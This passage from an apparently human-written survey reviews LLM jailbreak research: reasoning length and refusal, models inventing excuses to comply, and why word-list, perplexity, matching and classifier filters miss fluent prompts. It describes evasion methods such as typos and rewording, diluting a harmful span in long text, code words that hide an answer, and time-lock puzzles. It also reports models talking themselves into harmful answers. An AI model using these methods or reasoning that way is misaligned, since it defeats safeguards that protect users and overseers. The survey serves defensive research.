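Separate filters also make it hard to compare results across effort settings on commercial models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that a different attack on GPT-5 succeeded 14% of the time at minimal effort, 23% at low and 0% at medium. At medium effort, the service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model produced anything, so better reasoning probably does not explain the 0%.

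Long harmless text in the prompt does not seem to weaken refusal much. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b gave a safe answer 99% of the time when a harmful request was stated in full among 64,000 tokens. Yet it is one of the two models in which Zhao and colleagues saw R fall after just a few thousand tokens of puzzle reasoning. A model's own text may affect it differently from text in the prompt, but attention works the same way on both, so a simple lack of attention is unlikely to be the full explanation.

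Another difficulty is that a model may largely settle whether to refuse early in its reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from four models' activations at the first token of their reasoning. Given one prompt that a model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher chance of refusal 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision.

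If that also holds for prompts with puzzles, the attack may succeed at the start, when the model begins treating the prompt as a puzzle. The long reasoning that follows would then be a side effect. Ri and colleagues did not test such prompts, so this is a guess.

They also found that activations differed clearly at the start of the reasoning between cases where the model eventually refused and cases where it complied, became more alike in the middle, and diverged again at the end. A weak refusal signal partway through the reasoning may therefore be normal, even when the model goes on to refuse. This makes the fall in R harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues measured it before the reasoning was complete.

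Ri and colleagues' results also count against the optimistic view of reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

### Models that invent their own excuses

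Some reasoning models produce their own excuses for complying with harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had learned to reason from mathematics, science or code problems. Given the request "Call me a jerk", such a model might reason that insults are unkind, then suppose that the user is an actor rehearsing a scene, though the user has said nothing about acting, and write the insult. The excuse resembles the false accounts in Zeng and colleagues' misrepresentation technique, except that the model supplies it.

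On 313 plain harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After reasoning training, they did so 60% to 95% of the time. The judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the threshold for a harmful answer was only 2, so these rates may include some fairly mild answers. Invented excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer, so many of these cases need another explanation.

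The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach tested whether excuses influence a model or only explain a decision it has already made. They paused the model s1.1-7B whenever it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared the two versions in 102 cases, using directions in the model's activations that track compliance and perceived harm. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9, while the replacements changed each score by 0.2 or less. The excuses therefore affected the model's internal state. When the researchers strengthened the signal for perceived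 harm after an excuse, the model refused more often.

A small amount of safety training greatly reduced the problem. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules to its 1,000 science and maths examples. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on maths and science tests. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The training seems to have made the model less likely to act on its excuses without stopping it from producing them.

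These results suggest a different explanation for the results of Zhao and colleagues' pilot, which used s1-32B, an earlier model from the same family as s1.1-7B. Longer reasoning could have given the model more chances to invent an excuse, raising compliance from 27% to 80% without diluting the refusal signal. Counting the excuses at each reasoning length would help show whether this happened.

Excuses may also explain a result from DeepSeek-R1 models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a test that capped reasoning at different lengths, up to 1,024 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, attack success fell fairly steadily as the cap was lowered and was lowest with reasoning switched off. On a set of more elaborate jailbreaks, success stayed high until the cap allowed almost no reasoning. Wu and colleagues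 saw no such trend for harmful requests, although their models included some from the same series. Their shortest limit still allowed 100 tokens, which is long enough for a model to write an excuse.

### What could reconcile the results

Reasoning could help in some experiments and harm in others because what a model reasons about matters more than how long it reasons. A model that has learned safety rules and uses its reasoning to apply them to the request should refuse more reliably. One that has learned only to solve problems may use the same number of tokens to work out how to help. A puzzle before the request could also make a well-trained model refuse less reliably, by taking up reasoning it would otherwise have used on the request.

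*RAPO* (2026) reports that safety made up a larger share of the reasoning in refusals than in successful jailbreaks, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't establish that less reasoning about safety makes jailbreaks succeed, since a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

Zaremba and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the models were set to reason more. But at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The models seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. The attacking program also sometimes found distractions that kept the model reasoning for unusually long. The study is usually cited as evidence that reasoning improves safety, but it also contains an early sign of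 the weakness that Zhao and colleagues exploited.

A model's initial resistance to attacks may also matter. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b that could process images. Extra reasoning gave it little protection against manipulated images until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. After that, reasoning helped considerably. Text jailbreaks may work differently, but the result fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning training without safety examples left models much easier to misuse.

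An experiment could distinguish dilution from the simpler explanation that puzzles displace reasoning about safety. Researchers could have a model reason about a puzzle for either 1,000 or 47,000 tokens, then about the harmful request for a fixed number of tokens before it answers. If dilution is the cause, the model should still comply more often after the longer puzzle, but if the puzzle only displaces reasoning about the request, the model should refuse about equally often in both cases.

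## Why filters based on surface features miss these prompts

When safety training fails, a filter can still block the prompt or the answer. However, many filters rely on surface features, which are properties of a text that a program can measure without working out what the user is asking. Strings of gibberish stand out on these features, but persuasive, padded and reworded prompts mostly do not because they are ordinary prose.

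### Word lists

The simplest filter searches for forbidden words. It misses obfuscated and wordy requests, and if "jerk" is on its list, it would also flag a harmless question about where the word comes from.

A list can also contain phrases typical of jailbreak templates. When Piet and colleagues re-labelled the published collection of shared prompts, they first searched for a few such phrases. The search returned 318 prompts, 223 of them universal jailbreaks. They then read the remaining 1,320 candidates and found 715 more. The search had therefore found only 24% of the universal jailbreaks, and 30% of its matches were something else. The researchers used it to save labour, and a longer list would have found more. But people copied these templates from one another, and a persuasive prompt written for a single request may not share a distinctive phrase with any of them.

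### Perplexity

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts badly. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)],

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying them gives 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices between four equally likely tokens.

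*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports the average perplexity, computed with Vicuna itself, of successful attacks on the small model Vicuna. Gibberish suffixes averaged about 4,063. Prompts that combined tactics from real users' conversations averaged 8.65, and PAIR's prompts averaged 9.42. A threshold of 100 would therefore block a typical gibberish attack but let a typical fluent one through. The fluent methods also succeeded at least as often, on 93.1% and 94.3% of the requests, compared with 89.9% for gibberish.

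The comparison doesn't include ordinary prompts, so it doesn't measure how many of them a stricter threshold would block. The number is probably large, because the fluent attacks are already so predictable. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests because their persuasive prompts were coherent and had low perplexity.

Long fluent text can even hide gibberish, because perplexity is an average. If a 20-token string with a perplexity of 4,063 follows 535 tokens with a perplexity of 9, the whole prompt has a perplexity of

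exp[(20 × ln 4,063 + 535 × ln 9) / 555] ≈ 11.

A filter could avoid this by scoring short stretches separately. That would not help against a prompt that is fluent throughout.

### Matching known jailbreaks

Another kind of filter compares each prompt with a collection of known attacks. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) tested seven commercial and open-source tools on 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious. Many of the malicious prompts were prompt injections, so the results apply only partly to jailbreaks. One tool's similarity scanner caught 21.8% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the harmless ones.

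The shared templates suddenly stopped working well on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI may have used some form of matching to block them. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the blocked templates, the model still refused, so the refusals depended more on the template than on the request. The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard, although extra safety training on the templates could have had the same effect.

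They then altered the templates to see whether the safeguard would still recognise them.

| Change to the prompts | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewording by a language model, first version | 37.6% | 68.7% |
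| Rewording by a language model, second version | 35.9% | 71.4% |

Even a few typos helped the jailbreaks succeed, which suggests that the safeguard depended heavily on exact wording. On average, a 10% typo rate worked less well than 5%, perhaps because the extra typos weakened the jailbreaks themselves. Beating a prompt's original success rate took an average of seven to ten rewrites. If the table shows the winning rewrites, part of the improvement comes from picking the best of several attempts.

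### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. It could learn to recognise what a prompt asks for, but it could also rely on tone, vocabulary or anything else that separates the two groups in its training data.

Shen and colleagues tested three external filters with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Without them, the shared jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked the answers for content such as hate and violence, lowered that rate by 9.1 percentage points. OpenChatKit's moderation model, which checked both requests and answers, lowered it by 3.0 points. NeMo-Guardrails, which used a language model to check the requests, lowered it by 1.9 points.

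OpenAI's service did much better against the most effective jailbreak, cutting its success rate from 99.4% to 56.3%. The reduction was 83 points for health questions and 71 for legal ones, but only 19 each for fraud and malware. A filter that recognised dangerous requests should have shown roughly the opposite pattern. This may be because the jailbreak made the model abusive on every subject and the service detected the abuse. Some of the shared templates required profanity in every sentence.

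Yadav and colleagues used two tools to check their wordy prompts, but not the models' answers: OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, which scores text for qualities such as toxicity and threat. OpenAI's service lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 points, depending on the target model, and Perspective API did not lower it at all. The results don't show whether wordiness helped the prompts get past the tools, because they include no figures for the plain requests. Perspective API might miss those too, since a polite one-line question about committing fraud is not toxic or threatening.

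The way a classifier combines its scores can also matter. The following example is arithmetic, not a measurement. Suppose a classifier gives each token a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks any prompt whose average is above 0.5. "Call me a jerk" takes up five tokens, each scoring 0.9, so the classifier blocks the plain request. Now put the request in a prompt of 555 tokens, the average length of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, and let the other 550 tokens score 0.05 each. The average becomes

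(5 × 0.9 + 550 × 0.05) / 555 ≈ 0.06,

and the prompt gets through.

The classifier could instead use the highest average over any five tokens, which would still be 0.9. But if it checked the prompt in 111 separate blocks of five, and each harmless block had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would block

1 − 0.99^111 ≈ 67%

of harmless prompts of that length. Real classifiers combine tokens in more complicated ways, but their designers face a similar trade-off. When Piet and colleagues tested Meta's PromptGuard, which takes at most 512 tokens, they split longer prompts into segments and used the highest score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained one of Anthropic's filters on scores averaged over a sliding window, so that a single misleading token would not flag a whole conversation.

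### Detectors that age

A classifier's training data also goes out of date. To measure this, Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset, which has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, a detector retrained every week on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the original caught 95.8%. The researchers attribute the improvement to how slowly the jailbreaks changed.

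However, 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates with different harmful requests inserted, so the detector mostly had to recognise templates from its training data or similar ones. It did much worse on attacks from two automated tools that were missing from its training data, catching 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks written for a single request, as many persuasive prompts are.

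Piet and colleagues designed a second detector, active monitoring, for unfamiliar attacks. It takes a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer, replaces the request with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harmful answer the new prompts produce. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the same two tools. This method tests a jailbreak's effect instead of its wording, but it works only if the jailbreak can be reused for other requests. An argument for why the user needs to be called a jerk will not persuade a model to help with fraud, and the researchers found that active monitoring missed single-purpose jailbreaks.

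### Random changes and rephrasing

Some defences alter the prompt before the model answers it, or compare the model's answers to several altered copies. These defences can work against gibberish suffixes, because a program chose the exact characters and changing a few can stop the suffix from working. But a few typos in a persuasive paragraph don't change its argument.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences on their persuasive prompts. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within ten trials.

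| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Random insertions | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Random swaps | 92% | 76% | 80% |
| Random changes to one stretch of text | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Random deletions | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| The model checks its own output | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Splitting words into different tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Rephrasing the whole prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% |

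The random changes did little, while rephrasing helped much more. Rephrasing's effect on individual prompts may be larger than it appears in the table, because ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, the fall from 92% to 60% on GPT-4 would mean that rephrasing stopped nearly two-thirds of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. Requests vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide.

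Rephrasing also changes harmless prompts. It lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, from 8.97 to 7.99. Splitting words into different tokens lowered the score only to 8.75 but gave GPT-4 less protection. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GPT models understand altered text better than Llama-2 does, so changing the text is less likely to disrupt jailbreaks against them.

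Random changes did better against wordy prompts. Yadav and colleagues used SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and compares the answers. It lowered the success rate by 28 to 35 points, leaving between 47% and 66%. (The published table gives GPT-4o's drop as 40 points, but the two rates it lists, 86% and 56%, are 30 points apart.)

The reason it worked better here is unclear. Yadav and colleagues' program revised each prompt until it succeeded, so the prompts may have depended more on exact wording than ordinary prose does. The changes could also have made the answers worse without causing more refusals, since only answers scoring 10 out of 10 counted as successes.

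### Whether a filter must be as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argue that better filters of these kinds will not be enough, because a safeguard has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. They call this safety-capability parity. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can use any of the model's abilities, such as reading a code, to disguise a request or its answer.
2. A less capable filter lacks some of those abilities, so it may not recognise the disguised text as harmful.
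3. The gap will grow as models gain abilities that nobody predicted, perhaps including ways to hide a message in innocent-looking text.
4. Models can help attackers defeat their own safeguards.

The Base64 results support the first two premises. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so a filter built on GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have decoded prompts that GPT-4 could answer. An attack by Wei and colleagues supports the fourth premise. They had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in each request, then split those phrases into pieces. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of these requests, and Claude v1.3 to 59%.

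The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because a filter can block a message without decoding it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's input filter to reject prompts that tried to set up coded communication. Such a rule may also block harmless puzzles and encoded data.

Wei and colleagues' argument also does not explain why filters miss persuasive and wordy prompts, which are in English that a small model can read. In Shen and colleagues' test, NeMo-Guardrails ran on the same version of GPT-3.5 that it was protecting, yet it had the smallest effect of the three filters. This is consistent with the argument, because Wei and colleagues say that parity between filter and model is necessary, not that it is sufficient. But it suggests that for fluent prompts, a filter's training and instructions may matter more than its general ability.

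Small filters can work well when their training suits the task. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. The protected system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. The study's best-known result, more than 3,000 hours of human attacks without a universal jailbreak, is weaker evidence that a filter can be less capable than the model it protects, because the filters in that test came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

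Cunningham and colleagues later used linear probes to reduce the computation required. A linear probe takes activations that the protected model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm. The probe is tiny, but because it uses the larger model's processing, it might detect harm in a message that a separate small filter could not decode. It therefore meets the requirement that safety mechanisms be as capable as the model they protect, in a way that Wei and colleagues did not discuss.

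In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that answered all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Some attacks may still have answered fewer questions or given less detail. Experts outside the main testing programme had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version without probes, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Small filters can therefore make attacks much harder, but these results do not contradict Wei and colleagues' claim that complete protection requires safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model.

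### Filters that check the answer

An output filter can work despite a prompt's wordiness or emotional appeals, because the answer may still be plainly harmful. Sharma and colleagues' filter estimates after each new token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

An attacker can also disguise the answer. For example, a user could tell the model to write "teapot" instead of "jerk", then ask for an insult. Even a highly capable filter would struggle to detect the insult if it checked only the answer, because the prompt defines what "teapot" means.

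Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it answered more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output filters, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but the difference could be due to chance. If both systems had the same true rate, testers would still find two or fewer weaknesses in the exchange classifier about one time in five.

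Disguises can also make the model less useful. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A proof about some models

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the parity argument using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, however clever the solver. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. If secure time-lock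 puzzles exist, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way, but note that security flaws that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks. The result also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out linear probes.

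A second theorem shows that even an output filter with more computing time than the model can fail when harm is hard to judge from the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. Neither theorem predicts how often a filter will miss an ordinary persuasive or wordy prompt.

### The cost of blocking these features directly

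A filter that blocks long, emotional or digressive prompts would also block harmless ones from people who paste in contracts, describe a terrible week before asking for advice, or change the subject halfway through. Length is a particularly poor guide, since the successful jailbreak messages in Creo and colleagues' sample were only slightly longer than ordinary ones.

A filter that blocks persuasion techniques would also block people who give honest reasons for asking. As a partial remedy, *WildTeaming at Scale* describes adding harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks to safety training, so that the model does not learn to refuse the style itself.

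A filter can catch most attacks if it also flags many harmless prompts. Palit and Woods asked GPT-3.5 to label each of their 500 prompts as malicious or harmless. It caught 93.9% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 53 of the 121 harmless ones (43.8%). The researchers had written 30 of the harmless prompts to resemble attacks, so GPT-3.5 must have flagged at least 23 of the other 91.

False alarms are a bigger problem in real use, where attacks are rare. If r is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, t the share of jailbreaks a filter catches, and f the share of harmless prompts it flags, then

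share of alarms that are real = rt / [rt + (1 − r)f].

Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That is about 274 in every 100,000. The true share could be higher, because they only checked prompts that had led to a flagged answer. The table applies the measured share to three filters. The filters' detection rates come from different tests, so the results are illustrative.

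| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Real alarms per 100,000 prompts | False alarms per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 used as a filter | 93.9% | 43.8% | 257 | 43,680 |
| PromptGuard | 86.9% | 1% | 238 | 997 |
| Piet and colleagues' retrained detector | 99.7% | 0.1% | 273 | 100 |

About 81% of PromptGuard's alarms would be false, even though it flags only one harmless prompt in a hundred. For GPT-3.5, over 99% would be false. In Palit and Woods' test, however, 87% of GPT-3.5's alarms were real, because three-quarters of the prompts were malicious. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, even the retrained detector's alarms would be false 91% of the time.

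However, an alarm can lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues used a first filter that took little compute and flagged about 10% of traffic, then sent those conversations to a more accurate filter. Their final system, which also works in two stages, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. At that rate, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would get a false alarm at most about once every 100 days.

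## Defences that look for the underlying request

Word lists, perplexity scores and moderation tools mostly respond to a prompt's wording. Other defences try to separate what the user asks for from how they ask, so that the decision to refuse depends on the request. With a perfect defence of this kind, "Call me a jerk" would get the same response on its own, after a plea for sympathy, or inside two hundred words of official-sounding prose.

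Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, put the idea in mathematical form. They treat a prompt as a combination of a goal G and a framing F. The goal determines the benefits r and drawbacks b of complying, and the framing determines how much weight w each consideration gets. The model complies if

w(F) · (r − b) > U,

where U is a threshold it learned in training. Suppose that calling the user a jerk scores +1 for pleasing the user and −1 for unkindness, and that U is 0. If a plain request gives these considerations weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −0.2 and the model refuses. If the user claims to be an actor rehearsing a scene, and the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.4 and the model complies. Farzam and colleagues adapted this account from research on how framing affects people's choices. They did not measure such weights inside a chatbot.

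Framing often changes how harmful a request is, but the account assumes it never does. In describing the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic notes that whether the use of many security techniques is legitimate or harmful depends only on who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A chatbot usually cannot check either. Anthropic therefore planned to block high-risk security requests from everyone until it could better limit access to people it trusts. This policy should stop attackers who falsely claim permission, like those in the Talos logs, but it also stops professionals who really have permission.

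### Restating the request

Zeng and colleagues designed three defences against their own persuasive prompts. The simplest is a standing instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two reduce each prompt to its core request and give the target model only that summary. One uses GPT-4 to write the summaries. The other uses a copy of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained on persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them. They also trained it on ordinary harmless prompts so that it would not turn everything into a harmful request.

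The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within ten trials, and GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, the helpfulness test.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by the trained summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

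With the trained summariser, only one of the 50 requests succeeded on GPT-4, even though each had up to 400 attempts. But the summariser's training prompts came from the researchers' scan of GPT-3.5, and the model that wrote the attacks had learned from successful prompts in the same scan. The summariser therefore had the advantage of training on a similar style of persuasion, though the harmful requests were new to it. When GPT-4, a more capable model without this training, wrote the summaries, 46% of the requests got through. The trained summariser might do less well against arguments by a different writer.

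Both summarisers made GPT-4 much less helpful, probably because users often need the details that a summary leaves out, such as the text they want the model to edit. A developer could reduce this loss of helpfulness by using the summary only to decide whether to refuse, then having the model answer the original prompt. But if the summary left out the harmful request, the model would receive the full persuasive prompt instead of a harmless summary.

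The standing instruction reduced helpfulness by only 0.12 points. It worked better than GPT-4's summaries on two of the three models, but 19 of the 50 requests still succeeded on GPT-4.

These results are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Zeng and colleagues call their defences adaptive because they designed them for persuasive prompts, but they seem to have reused their earlier attacks to test them. An attacker who knew about a summariser could look for prompts that it would summarise as harmless.

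A similar defence, Intention Analysis, did worse in a test by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*. The model first states the main intention behind a prompt, then answers with that intention in mind. Known jailbreaks still succeeded 12.6% of the time, and disguised versions of them 25.4%. The defence also blocked 34.9% of harmless prompts, although these were hard cases that contained alarming words or imitated jailbreaks. The researchers suspect that the jailbreak templates misled the model about what the user wanted.

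### Recognising the method of attack

Xiang and colleagues' own defence relies on a database of known jailbreaks. A language model lists the strategies in each one and combines them into a short description, which the researchers call the attack's essence. For example, a prompt that had an amoral character insult the user might be described as "assigns an amoral character and tells it to ignore ethical rules". The description leaves out the harmful subject, and the system stores an embedding of the description.

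The system describes each new prompt in the same way and calculates the cosine similarity between the description's embedding and each stored one. If any stored description scores above 0.5, the system retrieves up to five of the closest, along with the jailbreaks they came from. A language model uses these as examples when it decides whether the new prompt is harmful. If nothing scores above 0.5, the model decides without examples.

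Despite its name, the essence describes how the attacker asks, but more abstractly than the wording does. The system considers what the user wants in the final decision. When the researchers removed this step and treated any close match as a jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from 5.7% to 35.4%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 2.2% to 36.3%. The abstract descriptions also helped. When the system kept the final decision but compared each new prompt directly with the stored jailbreaks, without first describing either abstractly, the attack success rate was 21.6% and the share of harmless prompts blocked was 22.1%.

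The 5.7% success rate is for disguised versions of the jailbreaks in the database, made by methods such as translation, ciphers and fictional settings. With Llama Guard, the filter that checks prompts and answers, the success rate on the same prompts was 42.4%. The test shows that the system recognises known attacks in new disguises. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot defend against attacks whose essence is missing from the database.

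Their choice of settings also makes the headline figures look somewhat better than they should. Changing the similarity threshold or the number of matches raised attack success to between 9% and 12%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked to between 3% and 10%. Every change made both rates worse, whereas a looser threshold would normally catch more jailbreaks and block more harmless prompts. This suggests that the chosen settings partly fit the particular test prompts.

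The system needs a capable model to write the descriptions and make the decisions. With a small Llama 3.1 model, 25.9% of attacks succeeded and the system blocked 17.2% of harmless prompts. Every prompt also requires extra calls to the language model before the chatbot can answer.

Xiang and colleagues also tried two automated tools that revise their prompts after failures. Without a defence, PAIR succeeded 12% of the time against Vicuna, and the other tool succeeded 98% of the time. With the defence, neither succeeded. But PAIR seems to have been unusually weak in this test, since it succeeded on 94.3% of requests against Vicuna in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The tools also had no information about how the defence worked.

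A list of attack types can help a detector even without a database. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, asking whether the user was attempting one. It recognised the attempt in 65.9% of them with basic instructions and in 78.0% when the instructions included the researchers' list of techniques. With the list, GPT-5 caught 13 jailbreaks it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise caught, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. However, the test included no harmless conversations, so it could not show whether the list also made GPT-5 more likely to flag those by mistake.

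### Separating goal and framing inside the model

Farzam and colleagues use a model's activations to try to separate a request from its framing. They had GPT-4.1 write some prompts with the same goal but different framings, and others with the same framing but different goals. For example, asking the model to call the user a jerk as part of a rehearsal has the same goal as asking for the insult directly, and the same framing as asking for a compliment as part of a rehearsal. The final 6,269 prompts gave more than 86,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

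They then trained a small network to convert the chatbot's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The chatbot itself did not change. Training minimised

L = L_pairs + λ₁ L_overlap + λ₂ L_rebuild.

L_pairs is low when prompts with the same goal have similar goal lists and prompts with different goals have different ones, and likewise for framing. L_overlap penalises similarity between a prompt's two lists. L_rebuild penalises the loss of information needed to reconstruct the original activations. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The researchers did not try to remove all overlap, because some framings only make sense with certain goals.

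The separation was only partial. On Llama 3 8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal list and the framing for 18%. In the framing list, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It compares each prompt's framing with the framings of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompts that differ most. Because it doesn't use the goal list, it may work for harmful subjects missing from its training. But it could also flag a harmless request with a strange framing, or miss a harmful one with an ordinary framing, such as a short claim of permission.

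FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly on eight small models when it used the layer that best separated harmful from harmless framings. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified 59% to 75% correctly, but on Llama 3 8B the two differed by only one percentage point.

Training the network takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and running it takes little extra computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations. But only someone with access to a model's internals can use it. The threshold is set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. If jailbreaks were as rare as in the WildChat sample, about 95% of the prompts it flagged would be harmless, even if it caught every jailbreak. So it would work better as a first check than as a reason to refuse a prompt.

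The main comparisons between FrameShield and other detectors used fixed prompts. They therefore do not show how well FrameShield would detect prompts from an attacker who knew it looked for unusual framing and made the framing more ordinary to avoid detection.

### Training on prompts that only look harmful

A developer can also train the chatbot to respond to the request instead of how it is presented. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a way to build training examples for this from real conversations. The researchers started with 16,854 prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, all of which had also drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct ones. These included adding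 a content warning, blaming the model in advance for refusing, and presenting the request as a joke.

Because the search began with flagged conversations, it probably missed some of the subtlest jailbreaks, where the moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers then had language models rewrite requests using two to seven tactics at a time. The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, contains about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It includes 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them. Another 82,728 prompts are harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and 78,706 are harmless requests written in the same style.

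If every elaborate role-play in its training ended in a refusal, the model could do well by refusing all elaborate role-play. That rule fails on a harmless lookalike, such as a similar role-play that ends in a request for a compliment, so the model has to learn to distinguish the requests.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns show how often harmful prompts succeeded, and the last shows over-refusal.

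| Safety examples | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | DAN-style templates | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
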